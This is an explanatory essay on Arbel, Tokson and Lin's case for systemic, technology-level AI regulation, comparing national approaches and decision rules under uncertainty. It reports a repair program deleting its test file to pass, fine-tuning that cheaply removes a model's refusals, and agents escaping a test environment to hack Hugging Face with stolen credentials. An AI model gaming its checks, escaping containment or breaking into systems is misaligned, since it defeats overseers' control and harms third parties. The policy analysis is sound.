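# Arbel, Tokson and Lin's case for systemic regulation of artificial intelligence

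## What the paper proposes and what it means by "systemic"

Governments can regulate particular uses of artificial intelligence (AI), such as screening job applicants or deciding who gets a loan. They can also regulate how companies design, train and test AI systems, whatever the systems are later used for. In *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, published in the Arizona State Law Journal in summer 2024, the law professors Yonathan Arbel (University of Alabama), Matthew Tokson (University of Utah) and Albert Lin (University of California, Davis) argue for doing both.

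Arbel, Tokson and Lin wrote when the federal government had just begun to consider regulating AI. Congress was holding hearings, and the White House issued an executive order on AI in October 2023. The professors thought legal scholars had contributed little on whether the law should govern the technology as such. Scholars had written about self-driving car crashes, copyright and corporate liability for algorithms, but had left the general question to companies and computer scientists.

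Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, told a Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023 that Congress should adopt "precision regulation". She meant rules for deploying AI in specific use cases and "not regulating the technology itself", according to *US Senate hearing showcases consensus for AI guardrails*, a report by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Arbel and colleagues cite her testimony and think Congress would make a grave mistake by following it.

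### A definition in a footnote

The professors define "systemic" regulation in footnote 22 as "regulation at the technology level, including during research and development stages". Their whole argument depends on this definition. Regulators would examine a system's architecture, the objectives its designers set, its training runs (the computation in which a model learns from data), its testing and its release.

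The article opens with an experiment that shows why the level of regulation matters. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology asked a language model from Meta how to obtain live 1918 influenza virus in order to release it. The model refused, as Meta had trained it to do. The researchers then spent about $200 on fine-tuning, a short round of further training, and the altered model gave step-by-step advice on recreating the virus. Meta had spent an estimated $5 million on the original. Arbel and colleagues concede that getting instructions is not the hard part of making a biological weapon. They are concerned about control, because the safeguard was part of the trained model and somebody with a copy and a small budget could train it away. Rules on hiring or lending cover neither the retraining nor the advice, although criminal law would still apply to a person who acted on the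 advice.

Rules of this kind apply across the economy. A general-purpose model, which can do many kinds of task and go into many products, may be used in a hospital, a bank and a school, and a duty on its developer covers all three. But breadth alone does not make a rule systemic. A statute against discrimination by AI in every industry would be as broad as anything the professors propose, yet it would still be use-based, because it would regulate what people do with a system, not how it is built.

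Other people use "systemic" differently. Some legal scholars contrast "systemic" regulation with rules that give individuals rights, such as a right to contest an automated decision. European Union (EU) law uses the term "systemic risk", which in finance refers to one failure setting off others until a whole market breaks down. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, describes how the EU's AI Act stretched the term to cover the wide effects that the most capable models may have on health, security, rights and society. Arbel and colleagues also use "systemic risks" to mean harms that spread through society. A harm can be systemic in that sense without requiring systemic regulation in the footnote's sense. For example, biased credit scoring may hurt millions of people, but a rule about credit scoring may still be the sensible remedy.

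The proposal is also more modest than its title suggests. Arbel and colleagues say they do not want all AI regulation to be systemic. They write that legislatures can pass laws against AI-based fraud or discrimination as well as laws on systems that improve themselves. For domestic law they offer seven principles but no draft bill. They want official approval before development and deployment, perhaps through licences, and a role for both agencies and courts, but they do not design a single new agency to regulate AI. Their main conflict with IBM is over whether the law may regulate the technology at all, but there is some room for agreement on agencies. In an opinion article for The Hill, Montgomery (2023) urged Congress to invest in existing agencies rather than create a new one. A lawmaker could take that advice and still adopt most of the seven principles.

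### Two kinds of risk

Arbel and colleagues base their case on two kinds of risk. The first comes from using AI widely and includes bias, fraud and loss of privacy, all of which were already visible when they wrote. Software that predicts who will do well in a job learns from past hiring records, which reflect past discrimination. Forbidding the software to consider race does little, because postcodes, income and occupation carry much of the same information. AI also makes fraud cheaper per victim, so a swindler can approach many more people, and the public may stop trusting any voice on the telephone. Privacy law usually relies on notice and consent, which fail when nobody can foresee what a company will infer. The retailer Target worked out from a teenager's purchases that she was pregnant, and the coupons it sent revealed this to her father.

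Other harms from wide use lay mostly in the future:

- **Unemployment.** Earlier machines took over simple or repetitive work, and the displaced could train for something better. AI threatens educated work, so the old remedy may not help.
- **Military use.** Autonomous weapons may fail in situations that no tester imagined. Weapons that work as intended make wars cheaper to start, and similar tools would help a dictator to watch and suppress opponents.
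- **Threats to democracy.** Convincing fakes make true reports easier to dismiss. Ten thousand objections to a bill no longer impress a legislator once a program can write them in a minute or two.

The support for these items is uneven. The entries on bias cite documented cases, while those on employment cite forecasts, and Arbel, Tokson and Lin themselves call the replacement of most human work conjectural.

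The other kind of risk, which computer scientists call the alignment problem, is intrinsic to AI systems. Nobody yet knows how to make sure that a system pursues the goals people intend, partly because those goals are hard to state. GenProg was a program that repaired other software automatically by trying out changes and keeping those that scored well. Its designers told it to make sure that a piece of software's output did not deviate from the outputs in a test file. GenProg deleted the test file, which left nothing to deviate from, so it met its target without doing the job. Arbel and colleagues compare the designers' task to writing a complete contract, in which an order to paint the house white must also rule out painting the windows and the cat.

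Two theoretical claims extend the worry to more capable systems. The instrumental convergence thesis is that systems with very different final goals would tend to seek the same intermediate ones, such as staying in operation and controlling resources, because these help with almost any goal. The orthogonality thesis, which the article takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is that capability and values vary independently, so a more capable system need not be more ethical.

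In 2024, Arbel, Tokson and Lin acknowledged that the evidence for these risks was thin. They had seen little sign of AI systems seeking power, knew of no serious harm from a misaligned system, and did not think the likelihood of a large calamity was high. More evidence came in July 2026, when Britain's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, and two leading developers published accounts of AI agents taking unsanctioned action against real systems and people during tests. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the institute counted nineteen such events in ten evaluation runs. These events were far from catastrophic, but they involved far more capable systems than GenProg.

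The line between the two kinds of risk is less firm than the article's layout implies. Arbel and colleagues first list discrimination and the inference of private facts as results of deployment, but when they argue for regulating the technology, they count both among the risks "inherent in the technology itself". How many of the listed risks call for technology-level rules depends on how one classifies such cases.

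### Three existing approaches

The article sorts national policies into three groups: applying existing law, ranking uses of AI by risk, and requiring tests or approval before use. Its examples are the policies of Britain, the EU and China in 2023 and early 2024.

Britain relied on the law it already had. In a 2023 white paper, the government told existing regulators to apply principles such as safety, fairness and transparency to AI within their own fields. Technical standards would support this work, and new legislation would follow only if it proved necessary. Arbel and colleagues object that this approach avoids general regulation of the technology and overlooks societal risks.

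The description still largely fits. Schwab and colleagues counted sixteen British instruments on general-purpose AI by the end of July 2026. Only two were binding, and each covered a single sector. In October, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described a government that could not agree how far rules should go. That same month, the government tabled a clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms, according to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), a critical commentary. Such a power would operate at the technology level, even though it would be part of a cybersecurity law.

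Parliament has pressed for more. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, lists gaps that include the lack of statutory powers to access models, of controls on training and internal deployment, and of a power to stop. Together, these missing powers and controls come close to systemic regulation. So far the government has chosen to seek international agreement first, using its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Constantin (2026) reported in *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'* that the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a British AI law in December because it could cut the country off from the newest models.

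The European Union's AI Act includes use-based regulation with several tiers. It bans some uses, such as scraping facial images indiscriminately to build recognition databases, places assessment duties on high-risk uses, sets transparency rules for chatbots and deepfakes, and leaves the rest to voluntary codes. Late in the negotiations, after the release of ChatGPT, legislators added duties for general-purpose models that apply whatever the use. Every provider must document its model. The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (individual arithmetic steps), and the provider must then also assess and reduce that risk. Carey points out that this second scheme has no tiers, because a model either poses systemic risk or does not.

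Arbel and colleagues criticized the Act because it did not address misalignment, did not cover military systems, and did little about systems that could improve themselves without human help. The Act still excludes military systems. The criticism about misalignment is now partly out of date, because the EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose models lists loss of control as a systemic risk. But Schwab and colleagues note that the code binds only the companies that sign it. A 2026 amendment to the Act, the Digital Omnibus, also removed the power of the European Commission, the EU's executive, to extend a code to everyone. Carey criticizes the Act more generally for leaving model providers to decide much of what systemic risk means in practice.

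Enforcement has begun with general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate them, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*. The Digital Omnibus postponed the duties for high-risk uses to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's July 2026 article *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The Act, which began as a list of uses, can therefore penalise the makers of models more than a year before its high-risk rules apply. It is disputed whether the Act covers research. Some lawyers argue that an exemption puts developers' internal testing beyond it, The Next Web reported in October 2026 in *EU investigates OpenAI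 and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*. If they are right, the Act does not cover the stage that footnote 22 expressly includes.

**China's** interim rules of July 2023 require companies to carry out a security assessment and submit it to regulators before offering the public a generative AI service that could sway opinion or mobilise people. Providers are also responsible for the content their systems produce and must work to improve their training data. Arbel and colleagues observe that the rules bind private companies but exempt the government's own use, including its surveillance and military systems. The rules also don't cover research, development or internal company use, so they are only partly systemic by the article's definition.

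A more recent Chinese proposal does regulate the technology itself, for trade and security reasons. On 16 October 2026, Beijing published draft export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters, AsiaOne reported that month in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. The draft adds no safety test for systems built and used in China.

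Beyond these three cases, the widest recent survey is by Schwab and colleagues. It covers twenty jurisdictions, including Britain and the EU, but omits the United States and China because it is limited to places that host no developer of the most capable models. They found 101 laws, guidelines, strategies and bills bearing on general-purpose AI as of 30 July 2026. Twenty-five of these govern a single sector, such as finance or elections, and contain 97 of the 382 provisions. The other three-quarters are about AI in general.

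The survey supports systemic regulation less strongly than it appears to, because it counts a document as general if it applies wherever AI appears, even if it regulates only the people who use AI. Of the prohibitions, 90 concern a use, 24 a capability and 13 an outcome. Only 22 per cent of all provisions are in binding law. The researchers chose their sample for range and based their categories partly on the EU's AI Act, which makes the EU look better, and they warn against generalising. Still, they found no jurisdiction outside the EU with a binding requirement that developers evaluate their models. South Korea comes closest, with a 2025 statute that requires AI businesses across the economy, including developers, to assess and manage risk.

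## Choosing whether to regulate AI itself or its uses

Arbel and colleagues begin by ruling out self-regulation. AI companies compete to be first with each new capability, and a company that slowed down to follow voluntary guidelines would fall behind one that did not. They conclude that government has to act. They would keep laws on particular issues, but they give four reasons for regulating the technology as well. Many of the risks are inherent in AI. A single regime would cost less than a separate law for every risk. Developers cannot control what happens to a general-purpose model after release. Finally, broad oversight may catch harms that nobody foresaw.

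### Risks inherent in the technology

Arbel, Tokson and Lin argue that some risks exist wherever AI systems operate, so a rule for one use will always miss part of the problem. Their examples are discrimination learned from historical data, the inference of private details, job losses, and highly capable autonomous systems, which are dangerous because they are powerful, unpredictable and hard to understand. They conclude that such risks call for action during design and development as well as later.

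The last example supports that conclusion best. If training produces a system that pursues the wrong goal, the fault lies in the system itself and is present in every product that uses it. Job losses are different, because an employer replaces a clerk with software when the software does the clerk's work well. The only design change that would remove that risk is making the software worse. At the design stage, a regulator could only allow the capability or forbid it, and the professors do not want to ban AI research. In their argument against self-regulation, they write that AI's risks "generally cannot be fixed through technical changes". If so, retraining workers or changing labour law may address some inherent risks better than inspecting the model would.

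The discrimination example also raises the possibility that "AI" is too mixed a category to regulate as one thing. The United States Code defines it as a machine-based system that can "make predictions, recommendations or decisions" for objectives that people set. That covers both a program that ranks job applicants and a language model that writes computer code. Arbel and colleagues focus on "AI systems", meaning models connected to the world through an interface, but both programs still qualify.

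Hiring programs and language models fail in different ways. A hiring program fails when it gives one group of applicants lower scores without good reason. To detect this, an investigator needs the scores, the applicant pool and the employer's cut-off, most of which don't exist when the developer finishes the model. A language model's failures depend more on its abilities and how it behaves when given a task, and a laboratory can test part of that before release. An official who licenses models could therefore learn a good deal about a language model but little about a hiring program. The official could still examine the past hiring records that the developer used for training, but a program that treats applicants fairly at one company may treat them unfairly at another. A threshold based on computing power, like the one in the EU's AI Act, would not cover an ordinary hiring program.

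A lawmaker can meet this objection by writing technology-level rules only for general-purpose and highly autonomous models, and leaving hiring programs to discrimination law. These rules would keep the strongest part of the first reason and would cover less than the phrase "AI as a technology" suggests.

### One regime or many laws

The second reason depends on breadth, so a smaller regime weakens it. Arbel and colleagues argue that a legislature may find it too hard, costly or slow to pass a law for every risk, and may leave gaps. A single approval process could consider immediate and distant risks together, before a system reaches the public. They don't estimate how much this would save. Since they would also keep issue-specific laws, the legislature would save only on the laws that the approval process made unnecessary.

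American states have mostly regulated AI piecemeal. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) tracked 210 bills in 42 states that could affect private companies developing or deploying AI, of which about 20 passed. Other trackers, using looser definitions, counted more than 1,000 bills that year. MultiState's *An Analysis of 2025 State AI Laws & Federal Preemption* (2025) counted 136 enacted laws. Of these, 110 imposed no requirements on private developers or deployers, because they dealt with subjects such as the government's own use of AI, deepfakes or school budgets. The best known of the other 26 is California's SB 53, which requires reporting from developers of the largest and most advanced models.

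Truth on the Market's *Regulating the Tool or the Trouble* separates bills on how developers design, train or evaluate a model from bills on what people do with AI. Roughly three-quarters of the state bills in its survey focus on use. The survey was intended to inform a dispute over whether Congress should override state AI laws. To resolve the dispute, it proposes a federal law on model building that leaves the states in charge of fraud, impersonation and discrimination. Arbel and colleagues could accept that division without giving up much of their position.

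These counts are weak evidence that separate laws are unusually hard to pass, because most bills of any kind fail. Even if legislatures licensed models, they would still need separate laws on how a state agency uses AI or who may share a sexual deepfake. Some use-based laws also appear to govern only conduct but indirectly regulate the technology. Truth on the Market gives the example of a fraud statute that makes model developers jointly liable when somebody else misuses their product. A developer could comply only by building the model differently. A legislature that passes many such laws may end up with an uncoordinated version of the systemic regulation it declined to adopt.

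### Models beyond their developers' control

The third reason is that people may use a general-purpose model in ways its developer did not intend. The article opens with the example of a released model whose safeguards outsiders cheaply removed. Copies also spread fast. Users downloaded Google's language model BERT 38 million times in February 2024 alone, and someone who runs a model on a home computer leaves hardly any trace. Outside programmers had already connected existing models to other software, in one case to spread disinformation on purpose. Because no regulator can watch every such use, Arbel and colleagues want regulators to act earlier. Drawing on the legal scholars David Lehr and Paul Ohm, they add that people make more of the decisions during a model's development, which gives regulators more to inspect and more chances to intervene.

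This argument is strong for models that anyone can download. It is weaker for models that run only on the developer's computers, since the developer can watch how customers use them and cut off those who misuse them.

Advocates of use-based regulation reply that harm occurs when AI is used, no matter who holds a copy of the model. Perault (2025), in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, compares AI with a hammer. The law punishes a person who injures someone with a hammer, but it has no separate regime for making hammers. He argues that legislators also did not regulate the technical protocols behind websites and email, and people who broke the law online were still liable. In his view, rules on model building would burden start-ups that cannot afford dozens of lawyers, and would not change whether a fraudster is guilty of fraud. He would rather train prosecutors, help agencies share information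 and enforce existing laws. Perault wrote for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in technology start-ups and has a commercial interest in lighter rules for developers.

The history is selective, because governments do control who may operate a nuclear reactor or experiment on deadly viruses, as Arbel and colleagues point out, and they do so without waiting for an accident. Perault is right that fraud committed with a chatbot is still fraud. But the hammer comparison holds only if a person decides to strike the blow, and in July 2026 an AI company had to explain an attack that, by its own account, no person had ordered.

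### The attack on Hugging Face

On 21 July, OpenAI announced that an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks with little supervision, had escaped an isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that the agent got into Hugging Face's servers using stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw. OpenAI was testing the capabilities of two of its models at the time, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI models escaped testing environment* (2026). Andrš (2026) notes in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that OpenAI's later technical report attributed the broadest confirmed role to a research model the company had never released.

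California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges in a lawsuit against OpenAI that the attack on Hugging Face by the company's AI agents lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only days later, when Hugging Face told it. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*.

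Rules on particular uses had little to apply to here, because no bank or employer was running the research model and no customer had misused it. A defender of use-based rules could answer that OpenAI was itself the user and that testing was the use. A law written on that basis would regulate how developers run their tests, perhaps by requiring them to cut off internet access or monitor their agents constantly. But Arbel, Tokson and Lin include regulation of the research stage in their definition of systemic regulation, so the defender would have conceded their main point.

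The attack also extends the third reason. The professors worried about containing systems "once they are released", but this one got out before release. A licence that a developer needs only before selling a model would therefore have come too late. The professors ask for approval before development as well as before deployment, which would at least have given an official a chance to ask about the test environment, though the official might not have spotted the flaw.

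### The research exemption in EU law

The attack made the dispute over whether the EU's AI Act covers models still being tested more practically important. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations, and that the cases raised this question.

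Lawyers had disagreed before the attack about whether the Act covers models used only inside a company. The law firm Quinn Emanuel reads the Act as excluding models that a company uses solely for research, development or prototyping before it puts them on the market. Weil, another firm, gives a more qualified answer in *Are you a GPAI model provider*. It says a model that stays inside the company is generally outside the Act, provided that it is not essential to a product or service and does not affect the rights of individuals. In *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a memorandum for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, Pistillo (2025) works through four readings of Article 2 that would bring internally used models within the law. He then considers the objections and treats the one based on the exception for scientific research and development as especially complex.

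The European Commission told Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that providers must assess and reduce a model's systemic risk "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". But Gianmarco Gori, a researcher in Brussels, told Soares that the EU's AI Act is product legislation, built on ideas such as "placing on the market", and that experts have no clear consensus on how the Commission's powers apply to a model still in testing.

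Weil's second condition may allow the Commission to act after a breach. Stanciuc reports an allegation that some of OpenAI's agents reached employee records at other organisations, with names, birth dates and addresses. A regulator could argue that a model involved in such a breach affects individuals' rights and therefore never qualified for the exclusion. This argument would not help much before a breach, because a company that expects its test environment to contain the model will also expect to be exempt.

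The available penalties are also a poor fit, because the Commission can order a provider to withdraw or recall a model from the EU market, but it cannot recall a research model that was never on sale. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a provider can also say it has shut the model down and moved to another. He suggested that regulators spell out what safeguards they may demand, which could include limits on internet access until a company has fixed the problem. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, concludes that the Hugging Face incident was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. A legislature that wants to cover research would do better to write a statute that explicitly ties developers' duties to the start of training or to internal use.

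### What general law could do afterwards

General law does not usually depend on whether a product has reached the market. In September, a nonprofit called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI, arguing that it "is responsible for the conduct of its agents", as Lotz (2026) reported in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*. The group argues that OpenAI broke California's computer crime statute by knowingly entering, or causing entry to, Hugging Face's systems without permission, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

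California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", arguing that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. He alleges a public nuisance (roughly, an unreasonable interference with the public's health or safety) and says that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law by misleading people about its testing. He wants a court order, the surrender of profits and $2,500 for each violation. OpenAI's spokesman told Boone that the suit appears to single the company out over a challenge every major AI lab has identified.

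If either suit succeeds, general law will have reached conduct that use-based rules missed and that the EU's Act may have missed as well. But the suits also show where general law needs AI-specific additions. The nonprofit relies on a section of California's Civil Code, written specifically for AI and in force since 1 January 2026, that stops a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing that it "autonomously caused the harm". European law may give developers more protection. Under the EU's Product Liability Directive, Gori told Soares, a manufacturer can argue that a product left its control against its will. Even in California, the nonprofit still has to show that OpenAI acted knowingly, which is difficult when the company says it found out from the victim.

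Evidence is also hard to get. Stanciuc reports that Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI in September and alleges that he received mostly public information, blog posts and redacted documents. A regulator with a standing right to inspect would not have to start with so little. If Bonta wins his court order, a judge may tell OpenAI how to test its models. That would also regulate the research stage, but only for one developer and only after an attack.

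### Unforeseen harms and what regulators can know

The fourth reason for systemic regulation is that models acquire abilities their developers did not plan. For instance, people later found that ChatGPT, which is built on a model trained on language, could play chess well. A legislature can forbid only the uses it has thought of, which is why Arbel and colleagues call separate laws "brittle and porous". They expect systemic regulation to work as a "catch-all" that does not require officials to predict the future.

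An approval test can hardly do that alone, since an examiner has to choose what to test for. Regulators need less foresight if they can, for example, require developers to report accidents, inspect their systems or stop a test. Bonta alleges that in the weeks before July OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had left the test environment. If the company had noticed and reported those signs, an official could have acted without knowing what the agents would do next. But a legal duty to report may not be enough to make a company do so. According to Soares, the Commission has admitted that OpenAI failed to file a report that the AI Act required after a May incident involving RubyGems, a software repository.

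Gregory Dickinson, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, draws the opposite conclusion from the same ignorance. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) opposes most laws written for new technologies. He traces a recurring cycle, from the printing press through elevators and comic books to ChatGPT, in which people marvel at an invention, come to fear it and then regulate it. He argues that tort, contract, due process and criminal law can govern AI as they governed earlier inventions, because "Fraud is still fraud. Harm is still harm." He allows for legal change but thinks it should be "rare, modest, and general".

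Dickinson takes his argument about knowledge from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who held in 1945 that good central decisions would require facts about particular times and places that no central authority can collect. Dickinson says AI makes this problem worse because regulators must guess how fast and in what direction the technology will develop, so they write rules before it is clear what the rules need to address. He also sees danger in captured agencies and outdated rules. Courts don't have to make such predictions, because they rule on events that have already happened and develop the law case by case. In *AI Regulation Is Coming to Your State*, the think tank FREOPP similarly says that legislators who want a new AI rule should first explain exactly how existing law fails to cover the conduct that worries them.

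This is a powerful argument against detailed design rules. A statute that prescribed a model's architecture in 2024 might have been useless by 2026, and no ministry can know how millions of people will use a general-purpose system. Both points count against the larger promises of the fourth reason, but they count for less against rules on testing. The facts that mattered in July were whether the test environment was secure and whether anyone was watching it. One company could have established both, and an inspector could have asked about them. Officials' lack of knowledge is a poor reason to reject duties to test, report and admit inspectors, because those duties are a way to obtain that knowledge.

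Courts also have a knowledge problem, because someone must first discover the harm and trace it to a defendant. Hugging Face did both within days, but the victims of a biased scoring system may never learn that they were harmed.

California's ban on the autonomy defence fits Dickinson's standard fairly well, since it is short, modest and leaves the rest of tort law alone. On FREOPP's question, existing law probably covers the break-in, but before July it gave no official the job of checking whether the test was safe. A lawmaker who relies on general law must be willing to let the first accident happen and determine liability afterwards. That was tolerable for an attack that Hugging Face survived, but it becomes harder to accept as the possible damage grows.

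## Deciding how much caution uncertain risks justify

Even people who want AI regulated disagree about how much damage it could do and which harms lawmakers should tackle first. Some want to focus on harms that have already happened, such as biased hiring, and consider talk of human extinction a distraction. Others worry mainly about extinction. Arbel and colleagues think Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, took this second view to an extreme by acknowledging catastrophic risks while lobbying against many rules for the present.

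### Present and long-term harms

The professors call this dispute a "false choice". Tokson, Arbel and Lin (2024) made the same case to a wider audience that April in *The False Choice in the Debate Over Artificial Intelligence Regulation*.

Some of Arbel, Tokson and Lin's reasons are legal. Legislators can amend a law against today's harms when new dangers appear. If the law requires officials to screen models, they may catch a dangerous one before release. Red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, can help identify both present harms and new dangers. It can show whether the model produces abusive text, and also how easily people can manipulate it and how much dangerous information it contains.

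Their political reason is that fear of catastrophe brings attention, money and supporters who would not have joined a campaign about discrimination or privacy. They add that people who recognise the present effects of climate change are also likely to recognise its long-term risks.

The legal reasons hold only where one duty covers both kinds of harm. A duty to red-team does, but an audit of a hiring program reveals little about whether a language model would break out of a test. The political reason is a prediction about coalitions, and the law professor Peter Salib's position gives some reason to doubt it. In *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many* (2025), Salib addresses commentators who say they favour targeted laws on catastrophic AI risk but oppose each actual bill. He does not discuss the professors' article.

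Salib's example is New York's RAISE Act, then awaiting the governor's signature. It required developers that spend at least $100 million on training to publish a safety plan and take appropriate precautions against disasters that kill more than 100 people or do over $1 billion in damage. The state could sue violators for $10 million to $30 million. Critics complained of vague terms and a shortage of auditors. Salib replies that such complaints apply to almost any law, and that rejecting this one would probably leave no law at all.

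Salib supports the bill because it is narrow. He is sceptical of AI regulation in general, so he might not support a bill that added discrimination rules or a general licence. Addressing both kinds of harm in one bill can therefore gain opponents as well as allies. But the false-choice argument does not require a single bill, and Arbel and colleagues expressly allow separate ones. Winter and Bullock (2026) note in *Radical Optionality* that California and New York have since passed laws requiring developers of the most advanced models to publish their policies on catastrophic risk. These laws cover few harms, but they regulate developers regardless of what their models are used for. A lawmaker can accept Arbel and colleagues' argument and still follow Salib's advice to pass the bill that is available.

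### From cost-benefit analysis to maximin

Under ordinary cost-benefit analysis, a regulation is worth having if its benefits exceed its costs. Arbel and colleagues ask whether some regulation would be better than the current near absence of it, which is easier to answer than whether AI is good for the world. They expect AI to improve cancer diagnosis, crop yields and disaster prediction. They think a technology can be this useful and still need regulation, as nuclear power and virus research do. They give no figures, so their argument supports some regulation but doesn't show how strict it should be.

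Arbel, Tokson and Lin argue that AI's future benefits are just as uncertain as its catastrophic risks, in reply to the possible objection that nobody can show a catastrophe is coming. Under Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, people can list the possible outcomes but cannot attach probabilities to them, so they cannot calculate an expected value (the sum of each outcome multiplied by its probability). Arbel and colleagues propose a precautionary approach instead, which means acting against a serious possible harm before its probability is known. In particular, they recommend maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

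For this step they rely heavily on the Harvard law professor Cass Sunstein, who is a more reluctant ally than their citations suggest. Sunstein (2020), in *Maximin*, calls the rule in general "a terrible idea for regulatory policy", because it is likely to reduce well-being. He finds it attractive under any of four conditions:

- The worst case is very bad and not improbable.
- The worst case is improbable, but so bad that avoiding it is still worth the cost in expected value.
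- Very bad outcomes are more probable than merely bad ones.
- Regulators face Knightian uncertainty.

Under the first two conditions, cost-benefit analysis may support the same action anyway. Under the others, Sunstein warns, the choice becomes hard if avoiding the danger would be very expensive or would sacrifice very large gains, such as the "miracles" that a new technology may bring as well as catastrophes.

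Sunstein applied the maximin rule to AI in a later article, *‘We simply do not know’*. He starts from the philosopher John Rawls's view that the rule is most plausible when probabilities are unavailable, the chooser cares little about gains above a secure minimum, and the other options could end intolerably. In an example from another philosopher, Stephen Gardiner, one option brings either $100 or a bullet, and the other either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Without probabilities, most people would take the second, because the extra $50 matters so little.

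AI does not fit this pattern well. Sunstein writes that eliminating its worst cases would also mean giving up extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. He adds that two earlier examples used to defend maximin, genetically modified crops and nuclear power, now look badly out of date. Still, he does not reject the rule, but would ask how much worse the worst case is than other bad outcomes, and what we would give up to avoid it. Regulators can often answer both questions roughly without knowing any probabilities. Where a catastrophe is possible and waiting to learn more is imprudent, he accepts strong protective measures: "if we end up taking too many precautions, well, so be it."

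### What the expert surveys found

Arbel and colleagues cite surveys to show that fear of catastrophe is no longer a fringe position, though they warn against relying on any single survey. They write that in 2022 most AI researchers saw at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe. The survey behind this claim supports it for only one version of the question.

AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) received replies from 738 researchers, a response rate of 17 per cent. The median respondent gave a 5 per cent chance that the long-run effect of advanced AI would be "extremely bad", and 48 per cent of respondents gave at least 10 per cent. A separate question about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment also had a median of 5 per cent. The median reached 10 per cent only when the question specified that humans had lost control of AI, a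 version that 162 people answered, according to Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Losing control is only one way that AI could cause extinction, so extinction by that route cannot be more likely than extinction from AI overall. AI Impacts suggests that the odd result may be due to chance, since different people answered each version, or that a specific story may sound more believable.

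Grace and colleagues repeated the survey in October 2023 with 2,778 researchers. Depending on the wording, between 38 and 51 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. Still, 68 per cent thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. The researchers disagreed about slowing down, with 35 per cent saying slower progress would make them most hopeful and 39 per cent preferring faster progress.

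Newer figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), based on a survey in May and June. The median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. The institute also asked about an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert put the chance of this by 2100 at 2 per cent if AI progresses slowly up to 2030, and at 10 per cent if by then it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

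Individual experts differ far more than these medians suggest. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists an estimate below 0.01 per cent from Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the field. Field's survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), found that many AI experts had little exposure to the main ideas of AI safety, which may explain part of the disagreement.

All these numbers are opinions, because there is no record of past AI catastrophes to count. Arbel, Tokson and Lin use surveys to show that the danger is substantial, which is hard to reconcile with their recommending a rule designed for cases where nobody can assign probabilities. Sunstein describes a middle position, "bounded uncertainty", in which people know the range a probability falls in but not the exact figure. A regulator can then work out the probability at which a rule becomes worth its cost and compare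 it with that range.

### A worked example

The payoffs in this table are invented to show how the decision rules differ. They are not estimates.

| | AI is benign | AI is not benign |
|---|---:|---:|
| No licensing | 100 | −1,000 |
| Licensing | 70 | −100 |

Licensing lowers the payoff by 30 points if AI is benign and raises it by 900 if it is not. Maximin compares only the worst outcomes, −1,000 without licensing and −100 with it, so it favours licensing even if the chance of the bad case is one in a billion. Expected value depends on that chance, *p*. It is 100 − 1,100*p* without licensing and 70 − 170*p* with it, so licensing does better once *p* exceeds 30/930, or about 3.2 per cent.

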